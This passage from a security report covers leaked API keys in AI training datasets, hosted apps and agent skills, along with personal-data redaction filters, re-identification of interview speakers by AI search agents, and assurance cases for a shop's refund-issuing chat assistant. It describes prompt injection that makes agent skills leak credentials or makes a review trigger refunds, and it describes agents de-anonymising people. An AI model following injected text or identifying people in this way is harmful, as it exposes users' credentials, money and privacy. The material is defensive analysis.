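These types make up at most 18% of the total. The number of secrets is a poor guide to the harm they could do. Many probably matter little. The median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes, and names such as "test" suggest that people made many of the databases for tutorials. But the largest held 618 gigabytes, and one secret gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on, by Ayrey's estimate, 3.7% of the world's population, or about 300 million people.

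Ayrey also estimates that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year in charges on the exposed OpenAI and Anthropic keys, assuming every account could spend up to its default limit of $100 a month. This isn't really a minimum, because the limit is the most an account can spend, and an account with no money or payment card behind it may not allow any spending.

### How one key reached 1,131 datasets

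Forty-four percent of the live secrets appeared in more than one dataset, and 19,380 appeared in ten or more. Nearly all the widely copied ones had passed through a few large scraped collections. The Stack (a collection of public code) and its copies contained 51,571 live secrets. The Allen Institute for AI's Dolma family of datasets contained 28,110.

The most widely copied key belonged to a customer of Infura, a service that connects programs to blockchains. Someone had pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation, which became part of WildChat, a public dataset of chats. Ayrey found the key in 10,162 places across 1,131 datasets. An AWS key from a Brazilian lender leaked in a similar way through another chat dataset, which others had copied about 18 times.

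The same secret can also appear on many web pages. Tech.co's *Amazon and MailChimp Login Details Found in AI Training Data* reported that an earlier Truffle Security scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, found 11,908 live secrets. One of them appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

Much of the copying starts from a few collections, so their publishers could prevent much of it by scanning for secrets before release. But the problem is still growing. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a scan of the newest version of The Stack, which covers 224 million repositories. The company tested the secrets in July 2026, almost a year after the crawl ended, and 543,699 still worked.

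Half of those secrets had been public for more than 784 days. The figure leaves out secrets that had already been revoked, so it doesn't mean that a typical leaked secret works for two years. The same bias affects the trend. Truffle Security found 3.7 live secrets per million files last changed in 2014 and 11.6 per million in 2025. Owners have had 11 more years to revoke the older ones, so the count would have risen even if people leaked secrets at a constant rate.

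Since February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked uploads containing secrets it recognises from reaching public repositories. This roughly halved the rate at which recognised types reached public code, but 51.8% of the live secrets were of types that the default settings let through. This is hard to fix because some secret keys look like public ones. For example, GitHub doesn't block keys for Google's Gemini models, which can be used to run up a bill, or Google Maps keys, which start with the same characters but are supposed to go in web pages.

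### What the other scanning companies found

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025. About 1.28 million were for AI services, up 81% in a year. The company added many detectors for AI services in 2025, which may account for part of the rise. It counted detected secrets without requiring proof that they had worked, except for the types most prone to false alarms. Its total therefore can't be compared directly with Truffle Security's counts of live secrets.

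GitGuardian also found 24,008 distinct secrets in public GitHub configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data. Of these, 2,117 worked. The leaks happen partly because many official setup guides include instructions to put keys directly in the file. It is safer to put only the secret's name in the file and have a secrets manager supply the value when the program starts.

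In 2025, 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, contained secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But for much of the year the Claude Code commits were about twice as long as commits written by people alone, so the rate per line of code may have been about the same. By December, they contained secrets no more often than commits written by people alone.

Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified leaks at 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies that have a presence on GitHub. Wiz searched places that ordinary scans tend to miss, including deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts. One Hugging Face token from a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models, so a thief could have taken the weights without attacking a server. The 65% figure may exaggerate the problem, because a single secret from one employee was enough to count a company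 as leaking.

All three companies sell secret scanning and benefit when the problem looks large. Their counts of live secrets are harder to exaggerate than their counts of raw detections, because a provider either accepts a key or doesn't, but the totals still depend on how they are compiled. Ayrey reports 3,343 live AWS keys in Hugging Face datasets, while Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports 8,482. The second figure may be higher because it includes keys that worked when the company first found them, at any time over four years.

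### Hosted apps on hubs that already scan

Model hubs also host apps, which can leak secrets through their code, container images and logs. Gu, Pu and colleagues collected 972,546 public AI apps from the hubs Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope for *Your Space is My Zone* (2026). They found 3,418 distinct hard-coded secrets in 4,846 of the apps with an open-source scanner.

Most of the secrets were in the source code of apps on Hugging Face, which already runs TruffleHog on every upload to a public repository. Gu and colleagues conclude that Hugging Face's scanner has large gaps. Ayrey's explanation is that the platform emails the author when it finds a live secret, but many authors do nothing. Gu and colleagues don't report testing the secrets, so some may also have been dead and triggered no email. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so it would be worth running TruffleHog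 on the same apps to see how many of the secrets it recognises and how many still work.

Container images spread secrets the way datasets do. The image for an official Replicate app contained a Hugging Face token from the company's team. Other developers built on that image, and the token turned up in 76 more apps.

Developers can also leak a secret after storing it correctly. Platforms tell developers to enter secrets in the app's settings, which the app receives when it starts. If the app then prints its settings while running, the secrets go into its log. Gu and colleagues found that any Hugging Face user could read the logs of any public app on the site, although the website showed the log button only to the app's developer. Their software flagged 936 apps for possible leaks of this kind. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94, which suggests that about 175 of the flagged apps leaked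 secrets. Many of the false alarms were apps that printed only the first few characters of a key.

Another 138 apps appeared to log credentials that users had typed in, such as OpenAI keys. The platforms could prevent both kinds of leak by restricting access to logs and masking secrets before storing them, but Hugging Face masked only its own tokens.

### Agents that print their keys

An agent skill is an add-on that combines written instructions for a model with scripts it can run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examined 17,022 skills chosen at random from the 170,226 on one marketplace. The researchers ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, both normally and with malicious instructions planted in the content the skills read. They found that 520 skills leaked credentials. In 83 of these, the developer had intended the leak.

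The most common mistake was leftover debugging code that printed a password or token. One skill for Google's office software, for example, printed the tokens that gave access to the user's account. Agent software passes printed text to the model, and anyone who can steer the model may be able to extract it. In an ordinary program, the text would appear only on the developer's screen.

The study counts 466 of the 520 skills as exploitable because they exposed a credential while running. This criterion is weak, since a password in the model's input has not yet reached an attacker. A more useful figure is the 328 skills that leaked credentials in at least one sandbox run with planted instructions. Using fake credentials made the test safe, but it also means the study doesn't show how many real keys attackers could have used.

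Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that a key pasted into an agent's chat may also enter the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes a recent incident in which a coding agent published one of Together AI's credentials in a public repository. An outsider used it to download stored samples of users' prompts from June and July 2026, then tested secrets found in them.

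The best protection is to keep the key away from the model. In the design that Kenney and colleagues describe, the agent only names the service to use, and a separate component adds the key to the request. In a small test of 16 checks, which they ran on a product their own company sells, the key never reached the agent or an unintended website. The design doesn't stop an attacker from tricking the agent into misusing the service, so the key still needs narrow permissions.

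### Can a model recite a secret?

A trained model might also reproduce secrets from its training data. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research in which models reproduced secrets they had memorised, and Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* raises the same concern. But finding a key in a dataset doesn't show that a model trained on it can repeat the key.

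A thief can use a memorised key only if the model reproduces it exactly. If a model got each character of a 40-character key right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce the whole key only 13% of the time. At 99% per character, that rises to 67%. Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so the Infura key, with its thousands of copies, is at greater risk than a key that appears once. Removing duplicates before training therefore reduces the risk, but removing the secrets is better.

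Developers can measure the risk by planting fake keys in the training data, some once and others hundreds of times, and then trying to extract them from the trained model. Because the keys are fake, testers can check whether an answer is right without logging in to a stranger's account.

A thief has little reason to query a model trained on public datasets, since it is much easier to download the data and scan it. Memorisation matters more when a company trains on private material. If the hospital group fine-tuned a model on its support chats, for example, people who could never read the chats might be able to query the model.

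### What to do when a secret leaks

If a scanner finds the hospital's database password in a public dataset, deleting it is not enough, because other people may already have copied it. In the study of agent skills, secrets that developers had removed from their own repositories survived in more than 50 copies made by other people. GitGuardian found that some owners of exposed container image stores took them offline, but the credentials inside still worked for anyone who had saved them.

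The hospital has to revoke the password, which makes every copy useless at once. If this would cut off a system that doctors need, staff can set up a new credential first. They should finish the switch within hours and meanwhile limit which machines can reach the database.

Replacing a secret is often the slowest part, because other programs may depend on it. GitGuardian analysed data that attackers had stolen from 6,943 computers and found that each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The hospital should search its own code, build settings and container images for the old password. The replacement should have only the permissions each program needs.

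Staff then need to find out whether anyone used the password, starting from the day it first became public instead of the day they learned of it. This may be impossible, since a company that keeps access logs for 90 days could examine only about 11% of a 784-day exposure and could not rule out misuse during the rest. Staff should also look for accounts or keys that an intruder created, since these would still work after the password is changed.

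If someone did get in, the hospital may have to notify patients and regulators. Either way, it should tell the dataset's publisher, so that the next version leaves out the password and any nearby patient details.

### Why warnings go unheeded

Many owners leave leaked credentials active for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys that had all worked when it first found them, and 88% still worked. Amazon had already noticed and restricted 929 of these, at least 112 of them three or more years earlier.

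Of the live Hugging Face tokens that Ayrey could trace, about 700 were in datasets published by someone other than the token's owner, and only 63 were in the owner's own datasets, so an email to the publisher would usually reach someone who could not revoke the token. Even when Wiz knew which company to contact, almost half of its reports failed to arrive or got no reply.

Other owners have little reason to turn off their keys. The median AWS account behind a leaked key spent three cents in July 2026, which suggests an abandoned experiment. But 768 of the live keys gave full control of a company's account, and their owners hadn't turned them off either. Some of these owners were probably afraid of breaking something, since a company that doesn't know which programs use a key can't safely turn it off.

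Providers are better placed to act because they can revoke a key without finding its owner. In one project, GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. The researchers then contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates, and the authorities revoked them all.

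GitHub forwards leaked secrets to many providers but doesn't require them to revoke anything. Hugging Face automatically revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan. Providers have reason to hesitate, because revoking a key without warning could shut down a customer's service. Amazon's restrictions are a reasonable compromise for the first few days, but leaving a key active is harder to justify after three years without a response. A provider could restrict a leaked key at once, give the owner a deadline and then revoke it. Issuing keys that expire within hours by default would be better still, because most would be invalid before anyone published a dataset containing them.

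## Personal data redaction as a control and as a rule for handling evidence

Nobody can revoke a leaked name or diagnosis the way they can revoke a leaked password, so the hospital group has to remove personal data before text reaches a log, a training set or a tester's report. Removing details from a tester's report also makes its findings harder to check.

### From raw text to redacted text

A redaction pipeline first searches for identifiers. Patterns work well for those with a fixed form, such as email addresses and card numbers. Names and street addresses vary too much for patterns, so the pipeline also runs a tagger, a model trained on examples to mark words that belong to a name or an address. Microsoft, which maintains the free redaction toolkit Presidio, says its detectors can use rules, a trained model or both. The surrounding words also help, because ten digits are probably a phone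 number if they follow "call me on" but probably not if they follow "invoice".

Detectors often mark overlapping passages. In "anna.keller@clinic.example", a pattern marks the whole address, while a name tagger may mark only "anna.keller". If the software removes only the name, the clinic's domain stays in the text. The cautious rule is to remove everything that any detector marked.

The pipeline then deletes each identifier, masks it with a label or replaces it with another value. By default, Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* uses the identifier's type as the label, such as PHONE_NUMBER. It can also encrypt the identifier, so that anyone with the key can recover it.

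Some tools replace personal data with realistic fakes instead of labels, because a label shows an attacker exactly where something is missing. In a trial of 100 queries described in *SurrogateShield* (2026), a language model tried to recover the hidden values. It recovered 1.53% of those behind labels and none of those behind fakes. The trial was small, so the difference may reflect only a few values. However, auditors may mistake a fake name for a real one.

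Names and secrets often appear in the same files. In 2023, the developers of StarCoder, a model that writes code, removed both from its training data in one pipeline. Handling them together makes sense because a dataset without names can still contain a working key to a database full of them. One key in the Hugging Face datasets gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data. But a pipeline that finds a working key should also alert someone who can revoke it.

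### Presidio and Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free model small enough to run on a laptop. It gives every token in a text one of 33 labels. One label means that the token isn't personal, and each of the others combines one of eight categories, such as private person, private address or secret, with one of four positions: the beginning, middle or end of an identifier, or a complete identifier in one token. A decoder then picks the most probable consistent sequence of labels, so it can't mark the end of an address without marking its beginning. Users can adjust the decoder to redact more text or less.

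Presidio is easier to adapt than Privacy Filter. The hospital could add a detector for its own patient numbers to Presidio, whereas changing what Privacy Filter detects requires training the model further. Microsoft notes that Presidio can trace how it reached each decision, which helps an auditor see why it missed something.

The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* reports 98% recall and 94% precision, counted by token, on a synthetic benchmark. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) independently tested the model on 32 benchmarks and compared it with Presidio's default settings on many of them. Uppala's scoring is stricter, because an identifier counts as found only if the tool marks exactly the right characters.

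| English test text | Presidio, F1 | Privacy Filter, F1 | Privacy Filter, precision | Privacy Filter, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic personal data | 0.431 | 0.855 | 86% | 85% |
| Customer support | 0.430 | 0.596 | 46% | 84% |
| Financial documents | 0.388 | 0.554 | 64% | 49% |
| Medical questions | 0.273 | 0.464 | 32% | 82% |
| Legal questions | 0.285 | 0.453 | 31% | 81% |
| Names in encyclopedic text | 0.497 | 0.397 | 68% | 28% |

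Privacy Filter did better than Presidio on every kind of text that contained personal data. It did worse only on encyclopedic text, which probably matters little because OpenAI trained it to mark private people, and encyclopedias mostly mention public figures.

The low precision on medical text is also partly due to the dataset's labels, which cover only details about the person asking the question. A tool therefore loses points for correctly redacting a relative's name. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter further on a tenth of the dataset and raised its token-level F1 from 0.545 to 0.962. Much of that improvement may have come from learning which details the dataset labels.

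Uppala and OpenAI disagree about how well Privacy Filter handles non-Latin scripts. Uppala advises against using it for them, after F1 scores of 0.027 in Ukrainian and 0.038 in Persian. OpenAI reports recall of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic. Uppala used encyclopedic text for this comparison and OpenAI used invented personal data, which probably explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because English scored 0.397 on encyclopedic text. A hospital with many Ukrainian patients should test the filter on Ukrainian records before relying on it.

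Privacy Filter also depends heavily on context. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home number" came just before them, but only 32% when they stood alone. Across all categories, recall without such clues was 58%. Numbers often stand alone in spreadsheets and database exports, so a hospital redacting these files should add patterns to match the number formats it knows.

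### What 98% recall means for a whole record

Recall per identifier can make a filter look safer than it is, because one missed name may be enough to identify a patient. If a filter catches each identifier with probability *r*, independently of the others, it fully cleans a record with *n* identifiers with probability *rⁿ*. At 98% recall, it fully cleans only about 67% of records with 20 identifiers (0.98²⁰).

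| Recall per identifier | Records with 5 identifiers fully cleaned | With 20 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Almost none |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A filter would need a recall of about 99.95% to remove every identifier from 99% of records that contain 20 identifiers each. In one of OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter found every email address and account number that came just after a clue, but its best overall recall on any test was about 98%.

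Misses are correlated, because a filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears in a patient's file. The misses then fall on fewer records, so more records come out clean than the formula predicts, but the same people are exposed repeatedly. According to its model card, Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming customs more often. The hospital should therefore measure recall separately for different groups of patients, as well as the share of records that still contain any personal data.

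The formula also treats all identifiers as equally harmful, although a leftover full name identifies the patient immediately and a leftover appointment date may identify nobody. As with secret scanning, the average can hide poor results on rare but important items.

### Identifying people after the names are gone

Even a filter with perfect recall removes only the types of data it is designed to detect. A transcript might contain no name but describe a neurosurgeon who moved to Canada in 2019 and writes detective novels, and a web search could probably identify that person.

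*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured this risk with 822 invented interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers, then told AI agents to identify the person behind each interview. Most of the agents could run up to ten web searches, but could not see results from the part of Reddit where these people had introduced themselves.

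The five best agents each identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching, using only what they had learned in training. When the six strongest search agents reported high confidence in a name, it was correct 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker with thousands of transcripts could therefore act only on the high-confidence answers.

Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews.

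| Treatment | Share of characters changed | Average success of the 12 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | None | 75% |
| Presidio masks the remaining named entities | 0.42% | 62% |
| Presidio masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 46% |
| Removal of passages that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35% |
| Replacement of true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

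After Presidio's masking, at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the speakers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached that rate alone. Presidio masks particular types of words, such as places and organisations, but most of the clues were in ordinary phrases about a person's job, projects and dates. False details protected speakers better, although some attackers detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

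Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone, which cut average success to 22%. This is a weak defence against a deliberate attacker, who can leave out the instruction. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

The 85.3% figure doesn't apply to people in general, because Wen and Li chose the 143 interviews from those that at least one attacker had already solved, and all the speakers had public profiles. They also tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, and counted 43 matches (3.4%) as verified. The 3.4% figure is uncertain too, because nobody could confirm the matches and the agents used a small model. The risk is higher for people with distinctive public work. Two earlier studies from 2026, both cited by Wen and Li, identified 6 of 24 and 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection.

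A hospital record about a local politician's rare disease may be easy to trace to the patient whatever the filter removes, while one about an ordinary broken wrist is probably hard to trace. The hospital can find the most exposed records by looking for unusual combinations of details, and then summarise them or leave them out.

### Anonymous and pseudonymous data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data. In pseudonymous data, a code replaces each name, but someone with extra information, such as a key or a lookup table, can still work out whom the code refers to. For that person, the data is still personal.

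The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains how to tell the two apart in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data counts as anonymous if the chance of identifying anyone is insignificant, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Those means include a web search, so the kind of attack Wen and Li tested is relevant in law as well as in theory. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that data is safe because nobody has a motive to identify the people in it.

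Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that don't identify anyone by themselves. If the institute can't identify the patients, the data may be anonymous for the institute while remaining personal for the hospital.

When a testing firm handles records on the hospital's behalf, as it usually does, the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the hospital's point of view, and the hospital can identify the patients. Giving the testers pseudonymised logs reduces the harm from a leak, but the GDPR still applies to the testers.

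The guidelines offer three checks:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about one person.

Data that passes all three checks is anonymous, while data that fails one may still be anonymous but needs further analysis. Most long interviews or medical histories would fail the first check, because few people share the same combination of details.

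A redacted dataset is anonymous only if the redaction protects everyone in it. If a filter leaves one patient identifiable, the GDPR covers the whole dataset unless the hospital handles that patient's data separately. A large log filtered with 98% recall will almost certainly contain such a patient, so the hospital should not call it anonymous.

The guidelines are a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. The law may also change. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, noted in July that EU talks on a package of amendments had touched on the definition of personal data.

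### One log entry, redacted three ways

Suppose a penetration tester finds that a billing clerk's account can open any patient's file. The hospital's log contains this entry:

`09:14:07 account=a.keller patient=4471902 action=read_file result=allowed`

An auditor wants to confirm the finding. How much the auditor can check depends on how the hospital redacts the log.

With deletion, the entry becomes `09:14:07 action=read_file result=allowed`. The auditor can see that someone read a file at that time but can't tell whether the log recorded who it was, which is a separate control worth checking.

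Masking changes the entry to `09:14:07 account=[ACCOUNT] patient=[PATIENT] action=read_file result=allowed`. The auditor can see that the log recorded an account and a patient. But if the next 40 entries look the same, the auditor can't tell whether one account opened 40 files or 40 accounts opened one each.

With keyed pseudonyms, it becomes `09:14:07 account=U-7f3a91 patient=P-b20d64 action=read_file result=allowed`. The software computes each code by hashing the identifier with a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so the auditor can see that U-7f3a91 opened 40 different files in a minute. If the hospital applies the same key to its list of access rights, the auditor can also confirm that U-7f3a91 had no right to open them, without learning the clerk's name.

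| What the auditor wants to check | Deletion | Masking | Keyed pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone read a file at 09:14:07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The log records the account and patient | No | Yes | Yes |
| One account opened many files | No | No | Yes |
| The account had no right to open them | No | No | Yes, with a matching list of rights |
| The account belonged to a particular clerk | No | No | Only with the key holder's help |

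The key is essential because without one, an attacker could hash all ten million possible seven-digit patient numbers in seconds and match them with the codes. The EDPB says that data is clearly not anonymous when its pseudonyms are this easy to reverse. The hospital should keep the key away from the log and the auditor, and use a new key for each audit so that nobody can combine the logs from several audits. Encryption also works if the same input always gives the same output, but many encryption tools deliberately vary the output, which would stop the auditor from matching entries.

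Keyed pseudonyms are the best choice for most security logs, but they reveal more than masking does. A colleague who knows that the clerk was the only person on duty at 09:14 can work out that U-7f3a91 is the clerk and then follow that code through the whole log. Rounding the times to the nearest hour would make this harder but would also hide the burst of 40 files in a minute.

### What a model may still remember

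If the hospital redacts its records before training, the model has less personal data to memorise. It may still have memorised some, because the filter will have missed some identifiers and the base model may have learned others before the hospital obtained it.

Training on one person's data can also affect what a model reveals about someone else. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on text containing real email addresses, each appearing only once. They gave the models 25,000 prompts and counted how many of the addresses the models produced.

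In one experiment, Borkar and colleagues removed every address that a model had output from its training data and trained it again from the same starting point. The retrained model output addresses that the first had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also led to new ones in the output. Retraining can change a model's output by chance, so they also retrained models without removing anything, and those models output fewer new addresses.

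The newly exposed addresses had been close to the threshold of memorisation from the start. They were easier for the first model to predict than the addresses that were never extracted. Removing the most easily extracted addresses seems to have exposed the next ones.

Removing most of the addresses is probably still safer than leaving them in. A model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, compared with 57 for a model trained on half. Adding addresses also made the existing ones easier to extract, by a factor of more than seven in one case. The danger is in removing one patient's data on request and then testing only whether the model still reveals that patient's data. The hospital should rerun its extraction tests for everyone whose data remains.

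Later training can also make a model reveal data from earlier training. Some email addresses that a model did not reveal soon after seeing them appeared in its output after it had trained on other text, usually text containing similar names. When the training was repeated without the similar text, 167 of 177 such addresses stayed hidden. A team that fine-tunes a model should therefore test for leaks from the earlier training data, which an outside developer may not disclose, as well as from its own. The experiments covered only email addresses and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in current models is unknown.

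The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it meets two conditions for every person in the training data. The chance of extracting that person's data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not.

The EDPB counts filtering the training data in a developer's favour but doesn't treat it as conclusive. It says regulators should also look at how often and how well the developer tested the model, and that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. It suggests stricter testing for a public model than for one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of strangers may attack a public model.

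Developers have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law when collecting the training data. Regulators should therefore expect detailed evidence of anonymity. The EDPB's opinion lists what a developer's records should ideally contain, including the threat model, the measures applied to each data source, and who tested the model, when, how and with what results.

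The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, suggest that before collection starts, developers exclude websites that routinely contain certain kinds of personal data. After collection, developers can filter by pattern and, where feasible, anonymise or pseudonymise what remains or replace it with synthetic data.

### Attacking the filter

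Testers can treat a redaction filter like any other control and try to get personal data past it. The easiest way is to plant records of invented patients in a staging copy of the system and search all of the filter's output for their details. Because the testers know what they planted, they can measure recall without reading real records.

Testers should vary the format of identifiers as well as the names. OpenAI tried this on Privacy Filter, and recall fell to 63% when extra spaces split the identifiers and to 67% when digits appeared as words. The filter also struggled when a text introduced a code word for an account number early on and gave the number much later. Patients write this way in chats, especially if they suspect that a filter is blocking them.

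Next, the testers should look for text that never reaches the filter. An application may redact its main log but write the full request to an error report when it crashes. Search indexes, caches and backups can also hold unredacted copies. Checking all of these for the planted patients' details will often find more leaks than testing the filter with more tricky formats.

The testers can also run a search agent on the redacted records, as Wen and Li did, to see whether it can identify anyone. They should use staff volunteers' records, because identifying a real patient would itself breach that patient's privacy, and every search query sends details from the record to an outside company.

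Even a perfect filter doesn't secure access to the system. The original records are still in the hospital's database, where an intruder with the password can read them. If the testers find no personal data in the redacted log, that result covers only the log and the filter. They still need to test the database, its backups and the accounts that can open them.

### Redacting the testers' own evidence

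Testers can collect personal data without meaning to. A chatbot transcript may include a patient's history, a tool log may capture a whole file, and a screenshot may show a colleague's inbox. If someone steals a test report that contains this data, the test will have caused a data breach.

The best protection is to collect less. Invented patient records work for most tests, and a tester who reaches real records can stop after one. If the testers have to keep real data, they should encrypt the original evidence, limit access to a few named people and set a date for deleting it. Everyone else works from a redacted copy. The report can include a hash of the original file, so that an auditor who later gets permission to open the file can check that it hasn't been changed.

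Screenshots need separate treatment because a text filter can't read them. Microsoft's *Presidio* includes a tool that finds and covers personal data in images, but someone should still check each result for faces and handwriting. Testers should save the covered version as a new, flat image, because a black box drawn over text in a document may leave the text underneath. A redaction tool that runs on the testers' own machines is safer than an outside company's service, which would receive the unredacted data.

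Redaction can also remove evidence that supports a finding. Privacy Filter's category for private web addresses includes IP addresses that identify a person, so it could remove the address an intruder used. It sometimes labels hashes as secrets, and testers need hashes to show which model file they tested. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* warns that too much redaction can remove context needed for auditing. Testers can reduce this loss by listing the fields they must keep, such as file hashes and version numbers, and exempting them from the filter.

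*Redakto* (2026) provides some evidence that redacted text remains useful. It presents a tool whose redacted legal and medical texts scored about as well as the originals on the language-model tasks tried. Redaction is probably more likely to make security findings less useful. A medical case can still be summarized without a name, but a prompt injection may depend on its exact wording, and replacing an email address in it with a label could stop it from working.

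Testers can check this by replacing the personal details in an attack with invented ones of the same form and running it again. If the original attack worked in 12 of 40 runs and the redacted version works in 11, the testers can publish the redacted version with its own success rate, and anyone with access to the same system can repeat it. If the redacted version fails every time, the testers should state in the report that the finding depends on the original text, and an auditor will have to examine the encrypted copy. The hospital should then keep that copy until someone has fixed the flaw and retested it, even past the copy's usual deletion date.

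## Combining the results into a claim that a system is secure

After testing a system, a company may have an assessor's report, a penetration test, nightly attack rates, a list of leaked keys and the results of a redaction check. Someone then has to decide whether the system is secure enough to use.

Suppose a European furniture shop rents a server to run a customer-support assistant built on an open-weight model. The assistant looks up orders, reads help pages and product reviews, and issues refunds. Suppose also that the system has six faults.

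| Fault | Should find it | Would probably miss it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible for withdrawing old accounts | Formal assessment | Penetration test | The assessor asks who does the job and compares the accounts with the staff list. A tester might break in through one old account, but would probably report only that account |
| The inference server lacks a security update | Penetration test of the servers | Red-teaming through the chat | The tester identifies the software version and exploits the flaw. Chat attacks target the model, whatever software runs it |
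| Text in a retrieved review can trigger refunds | Penetration test through the model's behaviour | Formal assessment | The assistant has permission to issue refunds, so every access control works as designed |
| A model update reopens an injection that the shop had repaired | Continuous red-teaming | Annual penetration test | The red team reruns old attacks after each update. The annual testers finished before the update |
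| One of 60 notebooks holds a live key | Secret scanning | Formal assessment | The scanner reads every notebook. An assessor who samples five has a 92% chance of missing the key |
| Debug logs hold customers' phone numbers | Redaction check | Secret scanning | The checkers search all the logs for invented customers' details. A phone number grants no access, so scanners don't look for it |

Testers sometimes find faults outside their speciality. A penetration tester who reaches the notebook server might find the key, but the shop can't count on it. The table also makes the methods look more complete than they are, because each fault in it is one that a listed method can find. Every test listed could miss a backdoor that someone trained into the model before the shop downloaded it.

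Secret scans and version checks are cheap, so the shop should run them and fix what they find before penetration testing. Otherwise it will pay penetration testers to report a missing update that a scanner could have found in minutes. The assessor's inventory should also come early, because testers can't attack a server missing from it.

Two findings can be more serious together than separately. Suppose a contractor who has left a shop still has an account there. The assessor rates this as minor because the account has no administrator rights. A separate report describes a key to the shop's refund service that was left in a notebook. This seems less urgent because only staff should be able to open notebooks. But the contractor's account still opens them, so the contractor can take the key and pay out refunds. The shop will notice the connection only if somebody reads both reports.

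### Writing an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that explains why evidence, such as test results and design documents, supports a stated claim about a system. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. A defeater is anything that would make the claim false or remove a reason to believe it. For example, the claim that an attacker can't drain the refund account is false if an attacker does so. If the shop learns that its automated judge missed successful attacks, the claim may still be true, but the shop has lost its evidence for it.

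The shop's tests can't support the claim that no outsider can get a refund the shop doesn't owe. After the repairs, its testers tried 3,000 varied attacks and got no wrongful refunds, but the true success rate could still be 0.1%. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a month, about ten could succeed. The shop therefore sets its refund service to reject any refund above €50, whatever the assistant requests, and makes a weaker claim: outsiders who can chat with the assistant or post reviews will obtain, on average, no more than €500 a month in refunds that the shop doesn't owe.

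The argument is that an outsider could get such a refund by manipulating the assistant, breaking into a server or using someone's credentials. The cap limits the damage from manipulation, and the shop has closed the other two routes.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulated assistant can cost at most €500 a month | No wrongful refund in 3,000 attacks; a €50 cap outside the model | A new model or tool; attackers who are more skilled than the testers or make more than 10,000 attempts a month |
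| Outsiders can't break into the servers | A penetration test, with every finding repaired and retested | A newly published flaw; a server outside the test's scope |
| Nobody has a credential they shouldn't have | Accounts matched with the staff list; a secret scan; the leaked key revoked | A departing employee who keeps an account; a key in a format the scanner doesn't recognise |
| An outsider has no other route | A design review by someone from another team | A route that nobody thought of |

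This case excludes the phone numbers in the debug logs because they don't affect refunds. The shop needs a second case for personal data, with its own claim and evidence.

A case that needs all of its parts to hold is less certain than any one of them. If the shop is 95% sure of each of the four parts, and the parts fail independently, it should be about 81% sure of the whole claim (0.95⁴). Its confidence in the last part should probably be below 95%, because that part depends on what one reviewer could imagine.

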